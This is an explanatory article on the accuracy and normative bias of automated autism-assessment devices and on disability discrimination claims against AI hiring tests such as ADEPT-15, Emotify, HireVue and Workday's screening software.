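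The researchers also retested 94 of the children, typically a week later. Agreement was moderate to good for head movement and for facing the screen (0.71 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect), but only 0.43 for the share of time spent looking at people and 0.28 for the delay in responding to a name. The last two measurements were the second and third most influential in the toddler study, so a toddler's result could depend partly on the day of the test, although older children's behaviour may vary differently from toddlers'.

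### Two devices cleared in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared two other devices as aids for doctors. EarliPoint tracks where a child looks during about 12 minutes of filmed social scenes. In the trial *Eye-Tracking-Based Measurement of Social Visual Engagement Compared With Expert Clinical Diagnosis* (2023), 475 children aged 16 to 30 months took the test at six specialist clinics, and 46.5 per cent were diagnosed with autism. The test's sensitivity was 71.0 per cent and its specificity 80.7 per cent. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of FDA-authorised products, notes that the trial's lead and senior authors co-founded and hold shares in the company that makes the device.

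The specialists were certain of their diagnosis for 335 of the 475 children. The device agreed with them on 82 per cent of those children, but only 62 per cent of the other 140. When the specialist is unsure, a disagreement doesn't show whether the device or the specialist is wrong.

In March 2026 the FDA cleared EarliPoint for children up to age seven. The clearance summary, which the consultancy Innolitics has published, covers 1,064 children in two trials. The company left out 252 because the clinicians were uncertain. The device now has a "borderline" result for scores close to the cut-off, and 136 of the remaining 812 children received it. For the other 676, sensitivity was 80.2 per cent and specificity 81.3 per cent. If borderline results count as negative, sensitivity drops to 69.0 per cent and specificity rises to 84.9 per cent. Together, the excluded and borderline children make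 up more than a third of the 1,064.

Leaving these children out makes the main figures look better, but the borderline category is sensible because a doctor who sees it knows to investigate further. The summary does not specify which children the company used to train the algorithm.

The second device, Canvas Dx, combines questionnaires from a parent and a clinician with the answers of trained analysts who watch home videos of the child. According to *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*, the company trained the algorithm on data from thousands of children. A child who scores above an upper cut-off gets a positive result, a child who scores below a lower cut-off gets a negative result, and a child in between gets no result. Moving the cut-offs further apart generally makes the remaining results more reliable but leaves more children without one.

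In the original trial, the device gave a result for only 135 of 425 children. According to the FDA's decision, 63 of the 78 positive results and 56 of the 57 negative ones were correct. *Digital Mental Health* reports that the device has since given a result for 63 per cent of children in ordinary use, and that 92.4 per cent of the positive results were correct.

In a newer and much smaller study, *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*, Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu (2026) used the device with 28 children at a specialist clinic in Washington, DC. The device gave a result for 22 of them, flagging 16 of the 17 who were autistic and clearing four of the five who were not. With only five non-autistic children, the specificity could be anywhere from 38 to 96 per cent. Nineteen of the 28 children were autistic, so calling every child autistic would have been right 68 per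 cent of the time.

| | SenseToKnow (2023) | EarliPoint (2026) | Canvas Dx (original trial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children tested | 475 | 1,064 | 425 |
| Children behind the accuracy figures | 377 | 676 | 135 |
| Non-autistic comparison group | Typical toddlers | Children with developmental concerns | Children with developmental concerns |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 80.2% | 98.4% |
| Specificity | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
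| Undecided | 66 of 377, counted in the figures | 136 of 812, left out | 290 of 425, left out |
| Flagged children who were autistic | 40.6% | 81.2% | 80.8% |
| The same, if 2% of children were autistic | 8.5% | 8.0% | 8.7% |

The three tools have similar specificities, but their comparison groups differed. SenseToKnow was tested on typically developing toddlers, while EarliPoint and Canvas Dx were tested on children whose development had already raised concerns. Those children are harder to classify correctly as not autistic.

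### Why most flagged children would not be autistic

The last row of the table gives the positive predictive value, the share of flagged children who have the condition, for a population in which autism is rare. Suppose every toddler in a region took the SenseToKnow test, and 200 out of 10,000 were autistic. The app would flag about 176 of the 200. It would also flag 19.2 per cent of the other 9,800, which is about 1,880 children. Only 176 of some 2,060 flagged children would be autistic. As a formula:

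positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

= (0.878 × 0.02) / (0.878 × 0.02 + 0.192 × 0.98) ≈ 0.085

Prevalence is the share of children who have the condition. At a prevalence of 2 per cent, there are 49 non-autistic children for each autistic one, so the app would need a specificity of about 98.2 per cent for even half of the flagged children to be autistic.

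The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new population, which may not be true. EarliPoint would probably give a negative result to a larger share of children if nobody had been concerned about them beforehand. The FDA has authorized EarliPoint and Canvas Dx only for children someone is already concerned about, and it requires their labels to state that they cannot make a diagnosis on their own.

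Perochon and colleagues use essentially the same calculation and report a predictive value of 8.8 per cent for the app at about 2 per cent prevalence. But when they compare the app with the usual parent questionnaire, they use 40.6 per cent for the app and 14.6 per cent for the questionnaire. The app's figure comes from a sample in which 13 per cent of the children were autistic, and the questionnaire's comes from more than 25,000 children in ordinary clinics. At similar prevalence, a flag from the app is less likely to be correct than one from the questionnaire.

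The app misses fewer autistic children than the questionnaire. In those clinics the questionnaire had a sensitivity of 39 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, so among 10,000 toddlers it would find 78 of the 200 autistic children and wrongly flag 490 others. The app would find 98 more autistic children but would also raise about 1,390 more false alarms, or about 14 for each extra child found. The app is therefore preferable if missing an autistic toddler is at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

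The team set the cut-off using the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which gives one percentage point of each equal value. In this population, one point of sensitivity is two autistic children and one point of specificity is 98 other children, so the rule in effect counts a missed child as 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The team chose the rule for its statistical convenience and does not defend that ratio, though some parents might agree with it.

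The app and questionnaire together appear to perform much better, with a predictive value of 19.7 per cent at low prevalence. However, the questionnaire had helped decide which children the psychologists evaluated and which counted as neurotypical, so some of its agreement with the final labels came from how those labels were assigned.

Some children wrongly flagged for autism have another neurodevelopmental condition. *Failure points in the early autism identification pathway* (Kurmashev and Karaieva, 2026) cites a study of children who failed at least one autism screen. Later, 18 per cent received an autism diagnosis and 59 per cent received another neurodevelopmental diagnosis, but clinics had referred only 31 per cent of the children to a specialist. Sending four times as many children into the same queue could make autistic children wait longer.

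### The case for finding autism early

According to *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement*, 80 per cent of parents of autistic children have concerns by the child's second birthday, but the median age of diagnosis in the United States is four to five. Poor, rural and racial-minority families wait longer. At the Washington clinic where Resnik and colleagues work, the wait for an evaluation was more than a year. An earlier diagnosis can bring therapy and school support sooner, and a ten-minute test could reach places that have no specialists.

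There is less evidence that screening every child improves their lives. Kurmashev and Karaieva cite a study of 36,233 toddlers in which autistic children who had screened positive were diagnosed at 38.5 months on average, and those who had not screened positive at 48.5 months. The questionnaire may have led to earlier diagnosis, but children who screen positive may also have more obvious signs, which doctors would have noticed sooner anyway. The US Preventive Services Task Force found insufficient evidence to judge whether screening children without known concerns does more good than harm. A more recent review reached no firmer conclusion on whether treatment helps children found through screening.

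The case for automated assessment is stronger for children whose parents are already worried, because a positive result is more often correct and the family already wants to know whether the child is autistic.

### Normative bias

A system can correctly identify a child as autistic and still lead people to treat harmless behaviour as a problem. *Neurodiversity-Aware Multimodal Affective Computing for Neurodevelopmental Assessment* (Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga, October 2026) calls this kind of error normative bias. It defines the term as treating a person's distance from the population's typical value as sufficient evidence of a problem, without establishing what the difference means for that person. The paper is conceptual, with no trained system or participant data, so nobody yet knows whether a system built to its requirements would serve autistic people better.

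The definition is narrow. Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga object to a developer or doctor concluding that people are impaired simply because they are unusual. They do not object to reference populations, deviation scores or training a classifier on diagnosed and undiagnosed groups.

SenseToKnow's prediction passes this test reasonably well. It estimates whether a psychologist would diagnose autism, and the American diagnostic manual requires significant impairment for that diagnosis. But Perochon and colleagues also suggest that doctors could use the app's report on each child to choose which behaviours to target with therapy. If a girl looks at people less than typical toddlers do, the report would flag her gaze. Somebody would still have to show that looking at people more would help her, and the app doesn't collect the data needed to show this.

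Normative bias also differs from demographic bias, which is a difference in error rates between groups such as races or sexes. The high rate of false alarms among Black toddlers is a demographic problem. If the developers recruited more Black children and brought the specificity for every race to 81 per cent, they would solve this problem, but a doctor could still treat every unusual gaze as something to correct. A system could also avoid normative bias but make more mistakes about Black children than about white children.

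To prevent normative bias, Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga want a system to keep several kinds of information separate until someone makes a decision. The usual deviation score compares a person with the population, and a second score compares the person with an individual baseline. In their example, two people both measure 0.50. The population mean is 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so both score +1 against the population. The first person's earlier measurements average 0.44 and the second's 0.52, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the first scores +3 and the second −1 against their own histories. Neither score shows whether the deviation is good or bad.

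A person with few earlier measurements has no reliable baseline, so the framework blends the personal mean with the population mean:

baseline = λ × personal mean + (1 − λ) × population mean, where λ = n / (n + κ)

Here n is the number of earlier measurements, and κ sets how quickly the baseline moves from the population mean toward the child's own mean. Suppose κ is 4, a child's own mean is 0.60 and the population mean is 0.40. After one measurement the baseline is 0.44, and after twelve it is 0.55. At a first visit n is zero, so the baseline is the population mean and the personal score adds nothing to a toddler's first autism test. It would be more useful for following a child after the diagnosis, for example to see whether a new classroom suits her.

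The framework treats context similarly. A boy may cover his ears far more often in a school canteen than at home. If the system pools all his recordings, a noisy day looks like a change in the boy. The system can instead compare his canteen recordings with earlier ones from there, but few children will have enough of them.

If the camera loses sight of a child's eyes, the system should rely less on gaze, and if too little usable data remains, it should report that. SenseToKnow partly meets these requirements by giving each session a quality score. But its decision trees also use missing data as a predictor, and it accounts for about 5 per cent of a prediction on average. A child's refusal to play the bubble game may well be informative, but a doctor would want to know that it affected the score.

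Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga also want developers to use the simpler model instead of their own if tests show that personal baselines add nothing to population scores or make the results less stable. Their framework does not measure whether a difference harms the person. It prevents a deviation score from replacing that judgement, which it leaves to clinicians.

### Behaviour that hides or relieves difficulty

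That judgement needs more than a count of unusual behaviour, as two habits common among autistic people show. Self-stimulation, or "stimming", is repetitive movement such as rocking or hand-flapping. Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga cite a 2019 study by Steven Kapp and colleagues on autistic adults' experiences of stimming, and note that it helps some people regulate themselves. Camouflaging is hiding autistic behaviour, for instance by forcing eye contact or holding one's hands still. It can make a person look less autistic without making them feel any better.

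A hypothetical seven-year-old girl rocks 25 times during a lesson. Her classmates average 10 repetitive movements, with a standard deviation of 5, so her deviation score is +3. Her teacher persuades her to sit still, and her count falls to 10, a score of 0. A system that measured severity by movement would record a complete recovery, even if rocking had helped her cope with the noise and she was now learning less and coming home exhausted because she was concentrating on keeping still.

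Camouflaging can also cause a test to miss someone who needs help. This probably matters little for toddlers but may matter more as developers extend their tools to older children. With borderline results counted as negative, EarliPoint detected 78.0 per cent of the autistic children under 31 months and 63.5 per cent of the older ones. Camouflaging could explain some of the gap, and so could doctors' tendency to diagnose the most obvious cases early, which leaves subtler ones among the older children they refer. The trials did not test either explanation.

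Unusual behaviour is related to difficulty. In the 2023 eye-tracking trial, the device's score correlated at −0.75 with specialists' ratings of social disability and at 0.65 with verbal ability. Among the autistic children in Aikat and colleagues' study, parents reported more social difficulties in those whose gaze followed a conversation less closely. These links make gaze a useful sign for doctors looking for children who need help. But they hold only on average, and the specialists' ratings are partly based on how a child looks at and responds to people, so the ratings and the device's score are bound to agree to some extent.

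### What developers regard as human

Autistic critics object to the standard behind many of these technologies as well as to their errors. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, reviewed research on robots for autistic people. Most of the studies followed the medical model and aimed at treatment, often with a human-like robot as a mentor. Most also left autistic people out of the design, and almost a fifth did not include their views at any stage. Autistic children prefer robots that do not look human, but only 13.9 per cent of the studies used one. This criticism is mainly about what happens after a child is identified as autistic, and it is compatible with wanting early identification.

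In *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 American researchers, designers and engineers who build human-like AI, such as chatbots and robots. An autistic researcher led the study. Each participant completed two interviews and two surveys. In one interview, participants reacted to scenes between colleagues, some of whom behaved in ways common among people with autism or ADHD.

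The developers wanted their systems to be personal and to use natural language. One called communication by text alone "overly robotic", and another thought that monotone advice would make a chatbot seem less human. Rizvi and colleagues point out that people say the same things about autistic speakers, many of whom prefer text because it is clearer and puts less social pressure on them. If developers treat an expressive voice as the mark of a person, then by their standard someone with a flat voice counts as less of a person. Using only flat voices would also be unfair, since many users like expressive ones, but a developer could offer both.

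Twelve of the 16 interviewees did not discuss how their work might affect other people's ideas of normal communication, although the interviewers asked about its wider impact. Twelve had not considered what neurodivergent users need. Several said accessibility was a job for someone else or for later, and six blamed their organisation's priorities.

With only 16 participants, the study can't show how common these attitudes are. The researchers also decided which remarks counted as biased, and a developer who dislikes monotone chatbots may not mind monotone speech in people. The study did not set out to recruit makers of autism tests, who work with clinicians and know far more about autism. Their tools face a related problem, though, because films of people talking to each other measure how a child responds to non-autistic conversation. Damian Milton's argument that autistic and non-autistic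 people misunderstand each other suggests also showing children films of autistic people talking. None of the studies of the three tools reports trying this.

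## Hiring tests and the difference between typical and suitable

To diagnose autism, a clinician needs evidence that the person has difficulty in daily life. An employer can turn down an applicant for an unusual test score without such evidence, and usually never learns whether the applicant could have done the work.

### What the job needs

Suppose a data-entry job requires typing 45 words a minute. An applicant who types 48 is fast enough, even if that puts her at only the 25th percentile of applicants. An employer who interviews only the faster half will reject her. The employer has a good reason to prefer faster typists if extra speed gets more work done, but a low percentile alone is not a good reason to reject her. If she types 48 words a minute with one hand, her method is unusual, but she still meets the requirement.

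Few jobs have a known requirement for optimism or sociability, so personality tools often take their standard from other people, either adults in general or the employer's best staff. Comparing applicants with staff can mislead, even though it seems more relevant to the job. For example, a software firm might always have hired people after long, friendly interviews, so its best staff may be sociable because of how they were chosen rather than because the job requires it.

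| Group | Share who are very sociable |
|---|---|
| The firm's best-rated employees | 80% |
| The firm's worst-rated employees | 80% |
| People who do not work there | 30% |

If a firm's interviewers prefer sociable applicants, a model trained to tell its best employees from outsiders will reward sociability, even if sociable employees there are no better at their work than quiet ones. Comparing the best employees with the worst would avoid this mistake, but it would provide no information about the quiet applicants the firm rejected.

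Job-relatedness is the requirement that a hiring test measure something the job needs. It became a legal rule in the United States through *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a race discrimination case the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high-school diploma or passes in two aptitude tests for its better-paid departments. Its pass marks were close to the national median for high-school graduates, who were therefore the reference population. Employees hired before the rule, many without diplomas, were doing the same jobs satisfactorily. The court held that a test that shuts out Black applicants must measure the person for the job, not the person in the abstract.

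An employer can show that a test is job-related if the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does, or if people with higher scores later do the job better. The second kind of evidence depends on how the employer measures good work. If supervisors rate people lower for being quiet, a test of sociability will seem to predict performance.

### What American disability law adds

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 has two rules that matter for hiring tests. Under the first, an employer may use a test that screens out disabled people only if the test is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. The rule protects individuals as well as groups, so a rejected applicant can complain without proving that disabled people in general pass less often.

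The employer's defence is narrow. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief*, filed against a test publisher in 2024, says the employer must show that the test measures the ability to perform the essential duties of the position and that the rejected person could not perform them even with a reasonable accommodation, meaning a practical change to the job or how the person does it. A related provision says that a test must measure the intended skill, and not an applicant's impaired hearing, speech or hand movements, unless the job needs those abilities.

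The second rule is that an employer may not ask about disabilities or require a medical examination before making a conditional job offer. After the offer, it may do both if everyone entering that kind of job has to take the same examination. This order protects people with hidden conditions, because someone who loses an offer after a medical examination has a good idea why, while someone rejected before an offer rarely does.

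It is less obvious whether a personality test counts as a medical examination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ADA at work, includes psychological tests designed to reveal a mental disorder but excludes tests of traits such as honesty and habits. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a company had given employees seeking promotion questions from an earlier edition of the MMPI. The company said it scored the answers only for their relevance to work. A federal appeals court still ruled that the test was a medical examination, because it was designed partly to reveal mental illness and could hurt the job prospects of people with a mental illness.

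### Aon's ADEPT-15

The best-documented dispute concerns ADEPT-15, a personality test from the consulting company Aon. Applicants see two statements at a time and must choose which one they agree with more, and how strongly. An algorithm uses their earlier answers to select later pairs from more than 1,000 statements. The test scores applicants on 15 traits, such as "Awareness", "Liveliness" and "Flexibility". Aon markets it for every industry and for "all functions and roles and at all levels".

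In May 2024 the ACLU asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, to investigate Aon. The company had advertised its assessments as "bias-free" and as having "no adverse impact", but the ACLU alleges that ADEPT-15 is likely to disadvantage autistic people and people with depression or anxiety. The ACLU's main evidence is a comparison of ADEPT-15 with two questionnaires that clinicians use to screen for autism. The table gives some of the pairs and the part of the American diagnostic criteria for autism that each resembles.

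| ADEPT-15 | Autism questionnaire | Diagnostic criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face." | "It is difficult for me to understand how other people are feeling ..." | Difficulty with non-verbal communication |
| "I tend to avoid large groups of people." | "I like to be by myself as much as I can." | Difficulty with social interaction |
| "I do better when things are consistent and predictable." | "I prefer to do things the same way over and over again." | Insistence on sameness |

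The first two ADEPT-15 statements are as the ACLU's client, an autistic applicant, remembered them, so the wording may differ slightly.

Some overlap between autism questionnaires and broad personality tests is unavoidable, because both ask about sociability and routine, which vary from person to person. The more important question is whether autistic applicants get worse scores. The ACLU cites a 2019 meta-analysis in which autism was associated with lower extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, and with higher neuroticism, the tendency to feel unpleasant emotions easily. Ten of the 15 traits in Aon's test come from the same model of personality, so autistic applicants probably score lower, but this evidence is indirect. The ACLU's *Model Card for gridChallenge Cognitive Assessment* (2024), which also covers ADEPT-15, says it is unknown whether Aon or any employer has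 analysed the test's effect on disabled applicants.

Aon's technical manual recommends comparing applicants with adults in general. The ACLU objects that these norms may not reflect disabled people's experience. Separate norms for autistic people would be a poor remedy, because applicants would have to disclose their diagnosis, and the employer would learn only how sociable they are compared with other autistic people. Neither comparison shows whether a lorry driver needs to enjoy large groups. Aon's suite for drivers and machine operators includes ADEPT-15, and the ACLU doubts that the traits it measures are tied closely enough to the duties of those jobs to satisfy the ADA.

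Two details in the complaint are more damaging than the overlap. In the 166-page manual, the ACLU found only one step against disability bias, a review by outside lawyers whose examples concerned words such as "seeing" and "hearing". And when Aon retested people after two weeks, the correlation between their two scores was below 0.7 for 10 of the 15 traits, although Aon tells employers on its own blog to accept no less than 0.7 from a test. The correlation was 0.44 for Awareness, one of the traits the ACLU considers closest to autism, so an applicant at the 84th percentile would on average be at about the 67th two weeks later.

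Aon rejects the criticism. Its spokesperson told Legal Dive that its assessments follow industry best practice and legal and professional guidelines, including the EEOC's, and that clients use them alongside other screening. Aon's interpretation guide tells employers to consider extreme scores carefully, because they are rarer and tend to indicate stronger preferences, and warns that people under stress may overuse a behaviour until it becomes a problem. The guide does not tell employers to reject people with extreme scores, but a busy recruiter could easily read this advice as a reason to prefer applicants near the middle.

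In December 2025 Dustin Jones, who has autism, post-traumatic stress disorder and depression, sued Aon and the sales company MarketStar in a federal court in Illinois, where *Karraker* is binding. His *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that MarketStar made applicants take ADEPT-15 and gridChallenge, a memory game, and rejected those below a chosen percentile. He also alleges that it applied "norm groups" that can hide or exaggerate differences between groups. If so, whether an applicant was rejected could depend on which reference population MarketStar selected.

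Jones's own case is harder to prove than the general one. He took both tests in February 2023 and MarketStar then interviewed him, so no automatic cut-off stopped him. He believes the scores influenced the final decision. Aon says clients also use other screening, which fits his account of the interviews but doesn't rule out that the scores affected the decision.

The lawsuit also misapplies the four-fifths rule, which compares groups' pass rates. Jones compares average scores instead, arguing that Black test takers' average on gridChallenge was less than four fifths of the highest group's. Pass rates depend on the cut-off. Black test takers averaged about half a standard deviation below white ones. If the scores follow the normal curve and half the white applicants pass, about 31 per cent of Black applicants do, and the ratio of 0.62 fails the rule. If 90 per cent of white applicants pass,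 78 per cent of Black applicants do, and the ratio of 0.87 satisfies it.

### Matching faces to emotions

Emotify, from the testing company Criteria, is closer to a clinical test. Applicants match faces to descriptions of emotions, and Criteria says the results measure emotional intelligence. On 6 October 2026, the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate. It alleges that Emotify closely mirrors diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out qualified applicants. It also alleges that using Emotify before a conditional offer probably breaks the ban on early medical examinations, which California law also contains. The ACLU's announcement does not include a response from Criteria.

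A well-known test of this kind is Reading the Mind in the Eyes, which asks people to name the mental state shown in photographs of eyes. When Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published the current version in 2001, adults in the general population averaged 26.2 out of 36, with a standard deviation of 3.6. Fifteen autistic men averaged 21.9, with a standard deviation of 6.6. If scores in both groups were normally distributed, an employer who rejected everyone below 22 would turn away about 12 per cent of the general population and about half of the autistic men. The autistic group was very small, and Emotify is a different test. Still, the figures suggest that such a test could screen out autistic people at a much higher rate than the general population, though many would pass.

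Criteria could argue that Emotify measures an ability that some jobs need. A hospital receptionist who notices that a visitor is frightened may do the job better. But the receptionist can also consider the visitor's words, posture and situation, and can ask. To defend the test, an employer would need evidence that people who match photographs more accurately do better in the particular job. Somebody must also decide which answers are correct. If they do this by asking what most people see in a face, an applicant with an unusual reading is marked wrong.

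The two legal arguments are independent. If Emotify is a medical examination, using it before a job offer is unlawful even if it predicts performance well. It is lawful as an ordinary skills test unless it screens out disabled people without being job-related.

### A deaf applicant and a video interview

Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025) concerns a woman known as D.K., who is deaf and Indigenous and speaks English with a deaf accent. She had worked seasonally for the software company Intuit since 2019 and, according to the complaint, had received good feedback and a bonus every year. In 2024 her supervisor encouraged her to apply for a seasonal manager's job. She had to record answers on HireVue's video platform, which offers automatic transcripts of what applicants say. She says she asked for an accommodation and did not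 get one. Intuit turned her down, with feedback that she should work on "effective communication" and "practice active listening".

The ACLU, Public Justice and others filed the complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC in March 2025. They argue that speech recognition often fails on deaf accents and the speech of people who are not white, so these speakers' scores will be too low. A program that scores only the transcript cannot tell a poor answer from a good one that was badly transcribed.

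Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive said the complaint wrongly assumed that Intuit had used an AI-based assessment in the interview. Intuit said the claims had no merit and that it gives applicants reasonable accommodations. If HireVue is right, the criticism of automatic scoring does not apply to D.K.'s rejection. The accommodation would still be in dispute, because a person watching a recording with bad or missing captions may also mistake an accent for poor communication.

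D.K.'s case differs from most hiring disputes because her employer, Intuit, already had five years of evidence about her work. The complaint says Intuit moved her from phone calls to written chat because of low scores from speech recognition, although customers had praised her on the phone. If this is accurate, Intuit relied on an indirect measure when it had a better one.

### Mobley v. Workday

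The largest case concerns recruitment software sold by Workday rather than a test that applicants knowingly take. Some of the software compares applications with job postings. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after companies that used its software rejected him more than 100 times. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, writes that the rejections often came within minutes. Other applicants have joined the suit.

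Part of the case concerns age, and in May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to sue as a group. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Workday had argued that its tools could affect applicants differently at different employers, for example if a tool trained itself on each employer's own workforce. Lin did not think this prevented a group claim at that stage, but it could matter later. If every employer has its own reference population, the same applicant might score well at one and badly at another.

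On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled on the plaintiffs' recent additions to the case and let a disability claim continue, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the software can screen people out through "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in their employment history. Someone who spent a year in treatment for depression has an unusual record, but the gap doesn't show what they can do now. The ruling did not decide whether the allegation is true. Workday says that its technology looks only at job qualifications, that it tests its products for harm to protected groups, and that its tools do not make hiring decisions.

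By September the plaintiffs were asking to represent a much larger class, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the two filings Workday made in response on 10 November. Workday opposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it said would cover millions of applicants, and asked Lin to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

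Workday argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the software was biased. A useful comparison would include all applicants and examine whether, where the feature was on, older or disabled people advanced less often than similar applicants. The plaintiffs have the same difficulty. According to court filings that Sellers cites, employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's software, but that total does not show how many rejections the AI features influenced.

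### Why the usual audit misses disabled people

Companies and regulators usually check a hiring tool by comparing selection rates between groups. The four-fifths rule, one such comparison, comes from 1978 federal guidelines that cover race, sex, religion and national origin but expressly exclude disability. New York City's audit law requires figures only for race and sex. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, notes that violations can cost up to $1,500 a day. But enforcement has been weak. City inspectors found one problem among 32 companies, while the state comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations when they reviewed the same companies in 2025.

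Adding disability to these audits would help less than one might expect, partly because the samples would be small. Suppose half of all applicants pass a test, and ten applicants have told the employer that they are disabled. If the test is fair to them, it will still fail the four-fifths rule 17 per cent of the time by chance. If it cuts their chance of passing from 50 to 25 per cent, it will satisfy the rule 22 per cent of the time.

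Larger numbers raise a different problem, because disabled people have little in common as test takers. The invented figures below describe a test that disadvantages autistic people but no one else.

| Applicants | Number | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 9,200 | 50% |
| Disabled, not autistic | 700 | 50% |
| Autistic | 100 | 20% |
| All disabled applicants | 800 | 46% |

The ratio for disabled applicants is 0.93, so the tool passes the audit, although autistic applicants pass less than half as often as others. Differences between conditions can also cancel out in the combined figure. Studies cited by the ACLU found lower openness to experience among autistic people and higher openness among people with bipolar disorder, so a test that rewards openness could favour people with bipolar disorder and reject autistic people. Sellers reports a similar finding by Stanford researchers,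 that a tool can pass an audit of its overall results while systematically screening out Black applicants. The remedy is to divide the data further, by condition or by employer, but this again leaves small numbers in each group. New York's rules let auditors leave out any category with less than 2 per cent of the data, and autistic applicants could easily fall below that.

Most importantly, many disabled applicants do not disclose a disability, and the ADA limits what employers may ask about disability before making an offer. If 80 of the 100 autistic applicants in the table say nothing, the audit counts those 80 as not disabled. Aon advertised a case in which applicants who reported a disability passed about as often as those who did not. That is mildly reassuring about the applicants who reported one, but it shows little about autistic applicants who kept quiet, perhaps because they feared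 rejection.

A test maker could run a better check without relying on applicants to disclose anything. It could recruit, say, 200 autistic and 200 non-autistic people who already do the same job, pay them to take the test, and compare their scores with their work. If the autistic employees score much lower but work equally well, the test is measuring something the job does not need. The study would miss autistic people whom no employer had hired, and it would cost more than calculating ratios from records the employer already has, but it would directly test whether scores relate to job performance.

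### The European ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The legislators' reasons include that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, that even one person's expression varies over time, and that employers have more power than employees.

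The Act makes an exception for medical and safety purposes. The European Commission interprets it narrowly in its guidelines, so an employer cannot rely on it to monitor staff for stress or burnout. Pain and tiredness do not count as emotions, so companies may detect whether a pilot is falling asleep. Software may also detect that someone is smiling, as long as it does not infer that the person is happy.

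The guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace, so a video interview that rates an applicant's enthusiasm from her face or voice is prohibited. But the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and gestures. It does not cover software that scores the words of a transcript, as Aon says its video tool does, or Emotify, in which applicants interpret other people's emotions. None of the four American disputes clearly involves a tool that the ban would stop. Other parts of the Act classify hiring software as high-risk and set requirements for data quality and human oversight.

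A California bill, AB 1883, would forbid employers to use AI to read or infer workers' emotional states, according to *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace* (Rosanes, 2026). HireVue had already announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, and Aon says it does not score visual cues because the technology is not advanced enough.

### The case for standardised tests

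Test publishers point out that hiring without tests is often worse. Aon argues that people bring their biases to hiring decisions, while a test treats every candidate alike. Noah Sasson's experiments on first impressions support the claim about human bias for autistic people.

David Autor and David Scarborough (2008) studied a retail chain as 1,363 stores replaced informal screening with a computerised personality test. Employees hired with the test stayed about 10 per cent longer. Black applicants scored lower on average, yet the stores hired about as many of them as before, probably because managers' informal judgements had already put them at a similar disadvantage. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced tests for low-skilled service jobs, and found that employees hired with the tests stayed about 15 per cent longer. Employees left sooner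 when they were hired by managers who overruled the tests more often.

These are good reasons to doubt that a manager's instinct is fairer than a test. But the retail study shows only that the test did no more harm than the managers, which doesn't make it "bias-free". Neither study reported results for disabled applicants, and staying in a job is only one sign of being good at it.

In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues re-estimated how well different methods predict job performance. If scores and performance both follow the normal curve, a correlation of r can be turned into something easier to picture, the share of people in the top half on the test who are also in the top half at work:

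share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

| Method | Correlation with performance | Top-half scorers who are top-half workers |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.19 | 56% |
| Emotional stability | 0.09 | 53% |

Choosing people at random would give 50 per cent. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and is scored by the same rules, do much better than ordinary conversations, which supports the industry's case for standardisation. The figures give less support to personality tests. Emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, predicts performance only slightly better than chance, and it is the trait on which autistic, anxious and depressed people tend to differ most from others. These are averages across many jobs, and a combination of traits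 can do better than one alone. Questions about behaviour at work also predict performance better than questions about life in general, but the ACLU says that ADEPT-15's statements often don't mention work.

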